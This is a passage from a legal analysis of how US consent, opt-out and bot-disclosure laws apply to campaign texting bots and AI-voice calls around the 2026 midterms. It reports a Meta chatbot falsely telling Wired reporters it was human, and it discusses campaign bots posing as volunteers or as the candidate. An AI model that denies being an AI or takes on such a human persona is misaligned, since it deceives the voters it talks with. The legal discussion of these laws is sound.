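On a similar question in 1992, the FCC reasoned that a business that captures a caller's number with caller ID, without notifying the caller, doesn't get permission to make autodialed calls to it. Everybody now knows that a text shows the sender's number, so a campaign could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to texts. But people who know their number is visible haven't necessarily offered it for later use.

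A campaign doesn't have a voter's consent just because it has their number. The FCC explained in its 2015 order that people don't agree to robocalls from an app just because their number is in the contact list of an acquaintance who downloaded it. A broker's database is at least as remote from the voter as an acquaintance's contact list. Voters who wrote their number on a registration form released it to election officials, not to every campaign that later obtained the file.

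The fourth step avoids this problem because the 2015 ruling on one-time answers depends on what the person asked for, not on where the sender got the number. This makes a voter's request, such as "where do I vote?", a better basis for consent than the number. RILA's customer texted first, while the campaign prompted the voter's question, but this difference probably doesn't matter much, since the voter could have ignored the opening text.

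### How far a reply goes

The 2015 ruling is also narrow. According to Hunton's *FCC Issues Clarifications Regarding the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* and a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it protects a text only if the consumer requested it, the sender sends it once and immediately, and it contains only the information requested, without other marketing.

If a voter replies "who is this?", a bot can give the campaign's name and explain that it is a virtual assistant. But a bot built to start conversations will probably also ask a question, such as which issue matters most to the voter. That clearly goes beyond answering the voter, but whether it breaks the conditions is debatable because it isn't marketing in the FCC's sense.

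If the voter then names an issue, the bot's next text is again replying to something the voter wrote. Long conversations are therefore easier to defend than they might seem. In the 1,000 long conversations from the earlier example, each of the bot's texts follows one from the voter.

Follow-ups are harder to defend. Suppose that three days later the bot texts the other 6,000 people who replied and asks whether they have a plan for getting to the polls. None of them requested that text, so the 2015 ruling doesn't cover it.

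The campaign could rely on the 1992 statement, which treats permission as lasting until the person gives contrary instructions. It could also note that when the FCC approved a single immediate answer in 2015, it did not decide that a second text would be unlawful. Both points are fair, but they fit some voters much better than others. A voter who writes "text me here about volunteering" has given fairly open permission, at least on that subject. But asking "who is this?" is hardly agreeing to weeks of persuasion, and calling it "express" agreement would be a stretch.

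A campaign can mostly avoid doubt about consent to follow-up texts by asking the voter. If the bot ends its answer with "Can I text you again before election day?" and the voter says yes, the campaign has prior consent for the follow-up and a written record of it.

### Who replied, and whom they thought they were texting

Phone numbers change hands, and a voter file may still list the previous owner. Hunton explains that consent must come from the current subscriber, not the person the caller hoped to reach. So if Maria agreed to a campaign's texts in 2022 and Dan now has the number, her consent doesn't cover texts to him.

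Relying on a reply helps the campaign because the person who wrote it is holding the phone. If Dan asks where to vote, he is making the request himself. The user may not be the person who pays the bill, but Frankfurt Kurnit describes the 2015 order as recognizing a number's "customary user" as well as the bill payer. An adult on a parent's phone plan can therefore probably ask a bot a question without involving the parent.

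A reply of "wrong number" suggests that any earlier consent came from somebody else. Software that looks only for the word STOP would miss this, but a language model would probably detect it. The campaign could then hardly claim that it didn't know. The 2015 order allowed callers one call to a reassigned number before they became liable, but a federal appeals court set that part aside in 2018. Callers can now check the Reassigned Numbers Database, which shows whether a number may have been reassigned since a given date.

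The voter may also have thought a person was writing. In 1992, the FCC didn't require people to know about the calling technology to consent to it, though one could argue that they must, because the TCPA requires consent for calls made with particular technology. The FCC's rules require the sender to mention autodialers or artificial voices only in the written agreements needed for telemarketing. For a text, the voter's mistake is also about who wrote it, which doesn't affect whether the autodialer rule applies.

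The objection is stronger when an AI voice phones a voter who expected a person, because the use of an AI voice is what requires consent. It is also stronger if the bot misrepresented itself, for example as Sam from the local office. A campaign that identifies its bot in the opening text, as the Wisconsin program did, avoids most of this dispute. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether someone who mistakes a campaign bot for a person has consented to its messages.

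### How a voter takes consent back

The TCPA doesn't explain how consent ends, so the FCC has set the rules. In 2015 it decided that people could revoke consent in any reasonable way that clearly expressed their wish, and that callers couldn't limit them to a method the caller chose. In 2024 it added a more detailed version of these rules to 47 CFR § 64.1200(a)(10). The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) listed 11 April 2025 as their effective date.

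Most of that version was in force on election day. If a text needed consent, a voter could revoke it by replying with any of seven listed terms: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe". Using a website or phone number the caller provided for opt-outs, or pressing a key or speaking to an automated opt-out system during a call, also automatically counted as revocation.

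The list of opt-out terms wasn't exhaustive. Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* quotes the rule, which let people use "any reasonable method" to say clearly that they wanted no more calls or texts. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* likewise explains that the listed terms didn't rule out other words and phrases.

A voter who used an unlisted method and then sued would first have to produce evidence of the request. A court would then presume that the voter had revoked consent, and the caller could try to rebut that presumption by showing that, given all the circumstances, the voter hadn't made the request in a reasonable way. Evidence of a request is much easier to produce for texts than for phone calls, because the voter's message is still on their phone.

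The caller had to honor an opt-out request within a reasonable time, and at most ten business days, which is long for a campaign. For a voter who texted STOP on Tuesday 20 October 2026, the tenth business day was 3 November, election day. Anyone who opted out later could have received texts until the polls closed if the campaign took the full ten days. However, a campaign whose bot answers within 30 seconds would have trouble arguing that two weeks was a reasonable time to remove a number from a list.

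The sender may also confirm the opt-out with a single text, which the FCC allowed in 2012 after a company named SoundBite asked about it. If the sender takes more than five minutes, it has to show that the delay was reasonable. The text may only confirm the request and must not promote anything. A bot could easily break this rule by trying to restart the conversation in a friendly way, for example by replying "Sorry to hear that! Was it something about the tax plan?" instead of "You're off the list."

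The "revoke all" part of the 2024 rules, which never took effect, would have required callers to treat a refusal of one type of message as a refusal of all their robocalls and robotexts, even on unrelated matters. Banks and electric utilities complained about the cost of connecting their separate systems. The FCC postponed it to April 2026 and then to 31 January 2027. JD Supra's *FCC Further Extends Effective Date for TCPA “Revoke-All” Rule* stresses that callers still had to follow the rest of the revocation rules in the meantime.

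### The order that took effect after the midterms

The second delay gave the FCC time to replace "revoke all". It had voted unanimously in October 2025 to seek comment on changes, according to Privacy World's *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2025). It then published a draft order for its meeting of 30 September 2026. Gayed's *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that the commissioners adopted the order 3–0.

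The passages of the final order that Wiley quotes in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* match the draft, so the FCC seems to have kept the main changes as proposed. The new rules were due to take effect on 25 November 2026, 22 days after the midterms, so no campaign could rely on them before election day. They apply to the next round of elections.

Under the first change, if somebody refuses an "informational" robotext, the sender may limit the refusal to that category of message. The FCC gave the example of a customer who rejects a bank's payment reminders but still wants its fraud alerts. It also noted a survey, submitted by the American Bankers Association, in which 62% of respondents worried that "revoke all" would make them miss messages such as fraud alerts.

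This reasoning is persuasive for banks but not for campaigns, because few people who text STOP to a candidate are worried about missing the next donation request. The change also covers requests for votes, since they count as informational. The new rule doesn't define "category", so a campaign might claim that persuasion, event invitations, donation requests and polling-place reminders are four categories, and that a voter must refuse each one separately.

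The rule is stricter for sellers. If a campaign sends a robotext advertising a $30 hat and the voter replies STOP, that reply revokes consent to all future telemarketing robotexts from the campaign.

The National Consumer Law Center, which had joined the bankers in asking for changes, supported opt-outs by category only if the message made clear that the refusal was limited and the caller offered an automated way to refuse everything. The FCC adopted the category rule without either condition and asked for comment on whether to require a way to revoke all consent.

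The second change lets a caller choose how people must revoke consent. The caller may designate one or more of the three methods that always counted before: an automated opt-out during a call, a reply using one of the seven listed terms, or a website or phone number. It must disclose its choice clearly and conspicuously in the text or on the call, and may then ignore requests made any other way. A caller that doesn't designate a method must still accept any reasonable one.

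It isn't clear how much a campaign must do to designate an opt-out method. Many mass texts end with a line like "Reply STOP to opt out", which discloses a method but doesn't tell the voter that other methods won't work. A campaign could argue that this line is enough, because the draft requires callers to disclose "the designated method" but doesn't expressly require them to call it exclusive. A voter could respond that nobody would read the line as a warning that a request to stop in plain English no longer counts.

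The FCC left several other questions open:

- Should callers have to honor a refusal within seven business days instead of ten, unless they can show that they need longer?
- Should everyone who sends robotexts have to accept opt-outs by reply? Senders may currently use one-way systems if each text explains this and offers another way to opt out.
- When should affiliates or divisions of one organization count as separate callers?

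The shorter deadline would make only a modest difference. Under a seven-day limit, callers would have had to honor by election day any refusal that arrived by Friday 23 October, instead of Tuesday 20 October. The question about one-way systems hardly affects texting bots, because they need voters' replies to hold a conversation. But the treatment of affiliates could matter to campaigns, because a candidate, a party and their joint fundraising committee may all text the same person. Comments were due on 25 November and replies on 28 December, so the FCC had not settled these questions by early December.

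### What common replies mean

Here is how the rules apply to some replies a bot might get, assuming its texts need consent. The last column also assumes the campaign has properly designated the seven listed terms as the only way to opt out.

| Voter's reply | On election day | Since 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| "STOP" | Revokes consent, at least for that type of text | Same |
| "Leave me alone" | Revokes consent | The campaign may ignore it |
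| "No me escriban más" (Spanish for "don't write to me anymore") | Almost certainly revokes consent | The campaign may ignore it |
| "I already voted" | Probably doesn't revoke consent | Doesn't revoke consent |
| "Stop lying about schools" | Probably doesn't revoke consent | Unclear |

"Leave me alone" isn't on the list, but it very clearly expresses the same wish. The Spanish refusal is just as clear to anyone who reads Spanish. Before 25 November, an English-only campaign might have argued that it couldn't reasonably understand the message, but a campaign using a bot that works in any language couldn't have made that argument. The new rule is harsher on Spanish speakers because all seven listed terms are English. A campaign that texts in Spanish should at least explain in Spanish which English word to send.

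"I already voted" is more ambiguous. The voter may want the texts to stop, or may just be answering a question. The older rule required the voter to clearly express a wish to receive no more messages, and this reply probably doesn't do that. A sensible campaign would stop trying to persuade the voter anyway, since they have already voted. But it might still want to ask for a donation or help with getting out the vote, and the reply doesn't clearly refuse that.

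The last reply contains a listed term but isn't a request to opt out. A simple keyword filter might remove the voter from the list by mistake. A language model would recognize a complaint about the campaign's claims, but it could also misread a real refusal as a complaint. The draft doesn't specify whether a listed term has to stand alone, so a campaign could dispute whether "stop texting me" counts, though it would be unwise to do so. The safest design is probably a filter that always honors a listed term sent by itself, and a model that handles all other replies and treats doubtful cases as refusals.

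If a voter texts STOP on Monday and asks on Thursday where to vote, the reasoning of the 2015 ruling suggests that the bot may answer. But the question doesn't obviously restore consent to everything the campaign used to send.

### When a campaign can ignore a refusal it understands

Businesses argued for exclusive methods largely on cost, telling the FCC that they had to process unusual refusals by hand or build expensive systems to recognize them. Some also accused people of avoiding clear opt-out instructions and using vague phrases to set up lawsuits. A JD Supra article responding to the 2024 rules had asked why seven standard terms weren't enough.

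These complaints are much weaker for a campaign with a texting bot. Software that can discuss property taxes in several languages can recognize "leave me alone" at almost no extra cost, and Convos advertises that its system already does so. The new rule makes no exception for callers who can recognize a refusal. If a campaign had designated a different way to opt out, the FCC's rules would let it keep texting a voter even after its bot had correctly recorded that the voter wanted no more texts.

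That fits badly with the FCC's own reasoning. The agency limited refusals to one category so that callers would follow what people intend, but exclusive methods let callers ignore a clear intention. A voter who sued could make this point, and the court would not have to accept the FCC's rule as the correct reading of the TCPA. The act requires consent, and it is hard to argue that someone who has written "leave me alone" still consents. A campaign that relied on the new rule to keep texting that person would be taking a risk.

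The larger gap is that all these rules apply only where the sender needed consent. In a 2025 order, the FCC explained that its "any reasonable method" rule "applies only to robocalls and robotexts that the called party has consented to receive". A bot's texts to people from a voter file usually aren't robotexts, so the federal revocation rules usually don't require the campaign to act when one of those voters replies STOP. Phone carriers do have their own opt-out requirements.

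The rules apply to AI-voice calls to mobile phones. If a voter tells the AI "don't call me again", the caller must normally honor the request. But if the caller has designated an automated opt-out as the only way to opt out, it is unclear whether telling a conversational AI to stop counts as using an "interactive voice" mechanism or whether the voter must use a separate menu.

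## State laws that require a campaign bot to say it is a bot

Consent rules determine whether a campaign may text a voter at all, while bot disclosure rules determine whether it must tell the voter that a bot is writing. A campaign can follow one kind of rule and break the other. For example, if a voter signs up for texts and a bot then chats with them as "Sam from the local office", the campaign has consent but has concealed the bot. An unrequested text that begins "I'm an AI assistant" discloses the bot, but the campaign still lacks consent to send it.

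The statutes don't really support Javaid's report that campaigns in North Dakota and California must identify a virtual assistant in their first message. North Dakota exempts AI-written text, and California prohibits only certain kinds of deception. Since 2020, New Jersey has required some political bots to identify themselves "at the outset," but it is uncertain whether that law covers text messages.

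### North Dakota's label for faces and voices

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) passed with no votes against it and took effect on 1 August 2025. It requires political content made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human" to carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." The law doesn't mention chatbots or first messages. A bot that only writes text doesn't visually or audibly impersonate anyone, and the law also exempts "content solely using artificial intelligence for text generation".

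The bill its sponsors originally introduced in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly was much broader. It required the disclaimer on any political content that AI had helped to create, including text, so it would have covered every reply a texting bot writes. That version may be the source of the idea that North Dakota regulates these bots.

The final law's main rule requires a visual or audible impersonation, and a written persona is neither. One could still argue that the law covers a text bot imitating a candidate, because the list of exemptions in the North Dakota Century Code's *Use of artificial intelligence* ends with a condition about not creating a new impersonation of a person's likeness or voice. Under the series-qualifier canon that the Supreme Court used in *Duguid*, this condition might also limit the exemption for text. But even with a narrower exemption, the bot's messages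 would have to meet the main rule's requirement of a visual or audible impersonation.

The campaign would need the disclaimer if it attached an AI-made photo of a volunteer to its opening text, or if the bot sent a clip in a cloned voice. Leaving it out is a class A misdemeanor under the North Dakota Century Code's *Penalty for violation of chapter*, so prosecutors handle enforcement.

Another North Dakota law may matter more when a bot falsely claims to be human. House Bill 1204, which took effect the same day, extended the state's ban on false political advertisements to text messages (State and Federal Communications, *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die*, 2025). The ban covers people who publish a false advertisement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth (KVRR, *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*). A campaign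 that told its bot to pose as a volunteer would know the claim was false, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a reply in a private conversation is an advertisement.

### California's ban on deceptive bots

California's bot law dates from 2018 and took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a campaign breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

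- It uses a bot to communicate with a person in California online.
- It intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- Its purpose in doing so is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- It wants to influence a vote, or to encourage a purchase or sale.

A campaign that clearly discloses its bot is not liable, but one that doesn't disclose it hasn't necessarily broken the law. For example, a bot might accurately describe a candidate's tax plan without mentioning that it is AI. The campaign may have hoped that voters would take the bot for a volunteer, but it is hard to see how it deceived them about the content. The case against the campaign would be much stronger if the bot wrote "I've taught here for 20 years, and I'm voting for her", because that statement is false as well as misleading about who wrote it.

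It is also doubtful whether a text conversation counts as "online". The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* treats an "automated online account" as a bot if software, not a person, is behind all or "substantially all" of its activity. It defines "online" as appearing on a "public-facing" website, web application or digital application, including a social network.

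A voter could argue that a phone's messaging app is a digital application and that it is public-facing because anyone can use it. A campaign could respond that text conversations are private and that a phone number isn't an online account. The law's background somewhat favors the campaign. The law review article *I Smell a Bot* describes the law's purpose as regulating accounts with features such as a screen name and profile picture, which may seem human at first glance. That description fits a fake Twitter user better than a phone number. But the definition doesn't exclude texts, and a court that cared most about protecting voters from deception could read it broadly.

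California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these doubts. It would have extended the definition of a bot to any automated "application" that a reasonable person could believe is human. Anyone using a bot would have had to make sure that it disclosed what it was in its first communication, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't otherwise mislead people about its identity. The attorney general or local government lawyers could have sued for $1,000 per violation.

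The duty to answer truthfully addressed the problem of chatbots falsely claiming to be human, which can happen even in chats labeled as AI-generated. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, recounts a test in which *Wired* reporters asked a Meta chatbot modeled on a chef whether it was an AI. It answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta pointed out that it labeled these chats as AI-generated.

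The bill passed the Assembly 77–2. Microsoft supported it, and the committee's analysis listed no registered opposition. Another committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and it went no further. Javaid's description of California fits this bill much better than it fits the law.

California's newer laws don't fill the gap. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) doesn't list AB 410 among the main AI bills lawmakers passed in 2026. The governor signed a bill requiring chatbot disclosure, but it covers customer service at businesses with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Another new law bars companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human. The state's AI rule for political ads, which took effect in 2025, covers only ads with an AI-made or substantially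 altered image, audio or video, according to State and Federal Communications' *California Governor Signs AI Political Advertisements Bill* (2024).

The bot law would also be awkward to enforce against campaigns. Perkins Coie writes that the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and that the law gives individuals no express right to sue. But the law itself doesn't set a penalty, so the figure probably comes from California's general law on unfair business practices, and a campaign may not count as a business. In the best-known dispute, customers of the weight loss app Noom alleged that their supposedly human coaches were bots. The case included several other accusations and settled for $56 million.

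### New Jersey's existing law and pending bill

New Jersey's rule is stricter and applies regardless of the campaign's intentions. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 486* (2019), which the governor approved in January 2020, prohibits using an online bot to "solicit support for any candidate, party or public question" unless the user clearly discloses the bot at the outset. A marked-up bill from the New Jersey Legislature shows that lawmakers considered a test like California's but replaced the language about knowingly deceiving people with a simple duty to disclose.

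The penalty is $2,500 for the first offense, $5,000 for the second and $10,000 for each one after that. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the bot. The law doesn't define what counts as one offense. If each of the 7,000 voters who reply in the earlier example counted as a separate offense, the penalties would total nearly $70 million. A court would be unlikely to impose such a penalty on a campaign, but the possibility gives a vendor a good reason to add a one-sentence disclosure to its texts.

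New Jersey also limits its law to bots that operate "online", but its definition of that word is a little more favorable to voters than California's. It includes a "computer or mobile application", meaning software used on a computer or mobile device, which includes a phone's messaging app. A campaign's best response is that the application must be public-facing and that a bot must be an "automated online account", which a phone number arguably isn't.

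The pending bill, A4729, avoids this dispute. It defines a chatbot as a software application, web interface or computer program that simulates human conversation through text or sound, according to O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The bill would apply when a chatbot uses generative AI to give voters election information, such as polling hours, or to describe a candidate's accomplishments, positions or qualifications. A clear disclosure to voters would have to come before the content. Penalties would be $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 for later ones.

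A4729 requires the disclosure to be permanent or hard for later users to remove, as far as technically feasible. That suits videos that people repost but not text messages, because a voter can copy one sentence from a conversation without the notice, and the campaign can do little to prevent it.

New Jersey General Assembly's *A 4729* (2026) doesn't appear to have been in force on election day, since its last listed action is a referral to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 11 May 2026. A companion bill, A4730, would require a notice at the start of any AI conversation in trade or commerce that a reasonable person would mistake for one with a human. It could apply to a campaign bot that sells hats.

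### Why other states' AI laws mostly miss texting bots

Many of the newer chatbot laws cover only commercial use. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes a growing number of states that require companies to tell consumers when they are talking to a chatbot, with different rules on when and how. Maine's law applies to chatbots used to "engage in trade and commerce with a consumer", according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. A bot that asks Maine residents for their votes is probably outside that law, but one that also sells campaign merchandise may be covered.

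Election deepfake laws cover politics but not conversation. More than 30 states had some law on AI-made media in political ads by June 2026, according to Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a label, some prohibit deceptive imitations, and others let people sue over unauthorized use of their likeness. A bot that writes "the senator voted against the school budget" doesn't imitate anyone's face or voice, even if the statement is false.

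Some broader laws could be exceptions. Tennessee lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 that requires a disclaimer on political advertisements made wholly or partly with generative AI, according to State and Federal Communications' *Tennessee Legislative Session Adjourns Sine Die* (2026). That description doesn't limit the rule to images and sound, so it might cover text messages. But the bill's stated concern is misleading AI-created "media", and a reply written for one voter is an unusual kind of advertisement.

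### When the campaign has to disclose

This table assumes that California's law and New Jersey's existing law cover text messages. It leaves out North Dakota because that state's law exempts written text.

| Situation | California | New Jersey now | New Jersey under A4729 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sends the opening text, and a bot answers | Only if the campaign means to deceive | Probably | Yes, before the bot discusses the election or the candidate |
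| AI drafts each text, and a person approves and sends it | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| A bot writes as the candidate | Safest to disclose | Probably | Yes, before the bot discusses the election or the candidate |
| The voter is in another state | No | No | Unclear |

A campaign bot may fall outside California's definition when a person starts the conversation. In the earlier example, people send 100,000 texts and the bot sends about 11,000, or roughly 10% of the total. If all of them come from one number and that number is the "account", it isn't a bot under California's definition, because substantially all of its activity would have to be automated. New Jersey's definition is harder to avoid this way, because it depends on whether a live person "directly generated" the account's actions, and a worker who presses "send" on a prewritten text arguably hasn't generated it.

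A court could also look at one conversation at a time. In a ten-text exchange, the bot would write five of the campaign's six texts, counting the opening one. That is a large majority, but perhaps not "substantially all". A campaign that gave the bot its own phone number would lose that argument.

New Jersey's phrase "at the outset" is also ambiguous when a bot takes over a conversation that a volunteer started. A notice in the bot's first reply may be soon enough, because that is when the bot's part of the conversation begins. But a voter could say that the interaction began with the volunteer's text. The campaign can avoid the problem by saying in the opening text that an AI assistant will answer replies.

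The wording of the notice also matters. The Wisconsin bot called itself a "virtual assistant", which many people would understand to mean software, but the phrase is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. "AI assistant" is just as short and much clearer.

If a person approves each text, California's law probably doesn't apply, since the texts are the result of a person's decision. *I Smell a Bot* notes that the state's definition of a bot allows for some direct human control. The answer is less certain in New Jersey because of the words "directly generated". Someone who rewrites the AI's draft has generated the text, which isn't true of someone who approves a draft every second. As with P2P texting, the answer could depend on how carefully the person reads each draft. A4729 raises a similar question, since it defines generative AI partly by its ability to produce unscripted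 output with "limited or no human oversight".

A campaign has the most reason to disclose that it is using a bot when the bot writes as the candidate. If the bot introduces itself as the candidate and doesn't mention AI, a court could easily infer that the campaign meant to mislead voters about the bot's identity. California's law also requires deception about the content of the message, but a line like "I read every one of these messages myself" would meet that requirement. The candidate's permission doesn't help the campaign, because these laws protect the person who receives the text.

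Campaigns can have difficulty telling which state's law applies to a text. California's law protects people "in California", and New Jersey's protects people "in this State", wherever the campaign is. A Texas Senate candidate whose bot asks people in New Jersey for donations may therefore need to disclose the bot, if a donation counts as "support". Area codes don't reliably show where people are, because people keep their numbers when they move. Voter registration is also unreliable, because a student may be registered in one state and live in another. Disclosing the bot to everyone is easier than working out where each voter is.

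### House and Senate campaigns may be exempt

Campaigns for federal office can also argue that federal law overrides state disclosure laws. The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office", and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the act, has applied that clause to a state disclosure rule for political calls.

The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2012-10* (2012) responded to a polling company that planned to have live callers survey New Hampshire voters about federal candidates. New Hampshire required people making certain calls disguised as polls to tell voters which candidate the call was for. The FEC concluded that the state couldn't apply this rule to surveys paid for by federal candidates or federal political committees. It reasoned that the rule required a disclaimer on the candidates' spending, and that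 only federal law may require disclosure about such spending.

A House campaign could make the same argument against New Jersey's bot law, since the law requires a notice on a bot the campaign pays for. New Jersey could respond that the notice tells voters what is writing to them and has nothing to do with campaign finance. But New Hampshire's rule also told voters something about the conversation, and the FEC still found that federal law preempted it. The FEC's opinion formally protects only people in essentially the same situation as the polling company, and a court might disagree with it, but it is still a serious obstacle to applying state bot laws in congressional races.

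The argument wouldn't help a group like Defend Our Courts in a state judicial election. It is unclear whether it would help nonprofits that discuss federal candidates without asking for votes, because the FEC couldn't reach the four votes it needed on that question.

### Whether states can compel the disclosure

The free-speech objection to disclosure laws is that they force campaigns to add words to political speech, which courts protect most. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman who had broken Ohio law by handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A campaign might compare its unlabeled bot to an unsigned leaflet, but the comparison is weak because McIntyre's readers knew the author was withholding a name, while a voter texting an unlabeled bot may not realize that anything is missing. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court also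 upheld a requirement that political ads identify who paid for them.

Two appeals court decisions on political calls suggest that a state law is easier to defend if it doesn't single out politics. In *Victory Processing v. Fox* (2019), the Ninth Circuit struck down a Montana law against automated calls that promoted political campaigns. In *Gresham v. Swanson* (2017), the Eighth Circuit upheld a Minnesota law that restricted recorded calls on nearly any subject unless the recipient agreed to hear them. Both cases concerned limits on calling rather than required notices, but by the same logic AB 410, which covered bots on every subject, would have been easier to defend than A4729, which covers only elections. Even a broad law carries some legal risk, because courts often treat an order to include particular words as a regulation of content.

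California's law on election deepfakes shows how a labeling requirement can fail in court. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-made election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law because the state had not used the least restrictive means of protecting elections. The law allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text in the video, which would have filled Kohls's screen. Mendez left in force a requirement that audio-only recordings include a spoken disclosure.

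Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, ended that exception by striking down the whole law. The ruling found that AB 2839 discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker" (quoted in Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona*). HLLI, which represents Kohls, reports in its case history *Kohls v. Bonta* that the judge also found the law too vague, partly because California couldn't say whether Kohls's video violated it.

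A bot disclosure avoids most of these problems. It takes only a few words, the bot can still make any argument, and the state doesn't have to decide whether a message is deceptive or harmful to an election. Burniston (2025) defends even deepfake labels because they compel only factual information, and "an AI wrote this" is plainly factual. But courts developed their lenient test for factual disclosures in commercial advertising cases, so a court might apply a stricter one to a campaign.

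California's bot law probably has the lowest constitutional risk of the three states' laws because it punishes only deliberate deception. For the same reason, it does little about a campaign that never mentions its bot. New Jersey's law gives voters much more information but carries more constitutional risk.

### Does disclosure make bots less persuasive?

The best experiments so far suggest that a bot label affects people's opinions less than campaigns may fear. Campaigns may resist disclosure because they expect voters to distrust a machine.

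*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages changed people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much views changed.

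Boissin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for conversations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. They told some participants the chatbot was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Both groups became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant difference between them.

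These findings may not apply to a campaign. "Expert AI model" is a more flattering label than "the Smith campaign's bot", and neither experiment measured votes. The participants had also agreed to take part, but a voter who sees "AI assistant" in an opening text can ignore it. Disclosure could therefore reduce the number of conversations without making any of them less persuasive. If disclosure cut the reply rate in the earlier example from 7% to 6%, the campaign would lose 1,000 of its 7,000 replies.

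Convos, by contrast, has the impression that some people talk longer when they know they are texting a bot, though Missey also told Campaigns & Elections that others are reluctant to talk to an AI. Both could easily be true, since people who dislike bots may leave early and those who remain may be unusually talkative. A campaign could test this by mentioning the bot in a random half of its opening texts and comparing the replies, but in New Jersey the texts that don't mention it might break the law.

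The experiments also affect the legal argument. If labels barely reduce persuasion, campaigns will find it harder to argue that disclosure damages their message, but states will also find it harder to defend disclosure as protection against manipulation. A state would do better to argue that voters are entitled to know whether anyone from the campaign is reading their messages.

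## Federal disclosure proposals and the attempt to override state AI laws

No federal rule specifically required campaigns in 2026 to tell voters that a bot was writing the texts they received. The FCC proposed a disclosure rule for AI calls and texts in August 2024 but hasn't adopted it, and the rule wouldn't cover most campaign bots. That leaves disclosure to state laws such as New Jersey's, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

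### What the FCC proposed in 2024

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) defines an "AI-generated call" broadly, as any call that uses machine learning or similar technology to produce a voice or a text and communicate with someone "over an outbound telephone call". The definition explicitly includes large language models, so it seems to describe a texting bot exactly.

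The duties that go with the definition are much narrower:

- A caller seeking consent for AI-voice calls would have to disclose that it intends to use AI.
- A sender seeking consent for autodialed texts would have to do the same if the texts will include AI-written content.
- A caller using an AI voice would also have to disclose this at the start of each call.

For texts, the proposed rule would require the sender to mention AI only when asking for consent. AAPC's *The Future of Political Texting* warned political consultants that AI texts would need "disclaimers upfront", but the rule doesn't require one in the text itself. If a voter signs up for robotexts on a campaign's website in March, and the form mentions AI, the campaign's bot could text that voter as "Sam" in October without mentioning AI again.

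The FCC explained that the rule also wouldn't apply to AI-generated texts unless they were sent with equipment that meets the TCPA's definition of an autodialer. Campaign bots generally don't meet that definition under *Duguid*, so the rule wouldn't require campaigns to disclose that they use AI in those texts.

This is how the proposed duties would apply to some common campaign messages:

| Message | AI notice when asking for consent? | AI notice in the message? |
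|---|---|---|
| A volunteer texts a script that ChatGPT drafted | No | No |
| A bot replies to a voter from the voter file | No | No |
| A bot texts numbers that an autodialer generated | Yes | No |
| An AI voice phones a mobile | Yes | Yes |
| An AI voice phones a landline under the three-call exemption | No, because the call needs no consent | Yes |
| A volunteer phones and reads an AI-written script | No | No |

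The FCC used the word "outbound" because the TCPA covers calls that a caller makes, not technology that answers incoming calls, and because the agency didn't want to burden ordinary customer service lines. A campaign might also argue that its bot is like such a line because it only answers voters who have written to it. But a customer service system speaks during the call the customer made, whereas a bot's reply is probably a new call under *Howard*.

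The FCC asked whether callers could keep relying on consent they had obtained before the new rule, which would matter to campaigns with old supporter lists. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI-voice calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same caller.

### The consultants' objections

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) opposed the FCC's proposal in a 2024 letter to the agency's chair, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules*. The AAPC had denounced the fake Biden call earlier that year and wrote that it still opposed deceptive calls and texts. It mainly argued that the FCC was regulating the wrong thing, because people can deceive voters without AI, and not every use of AI is deceptive.

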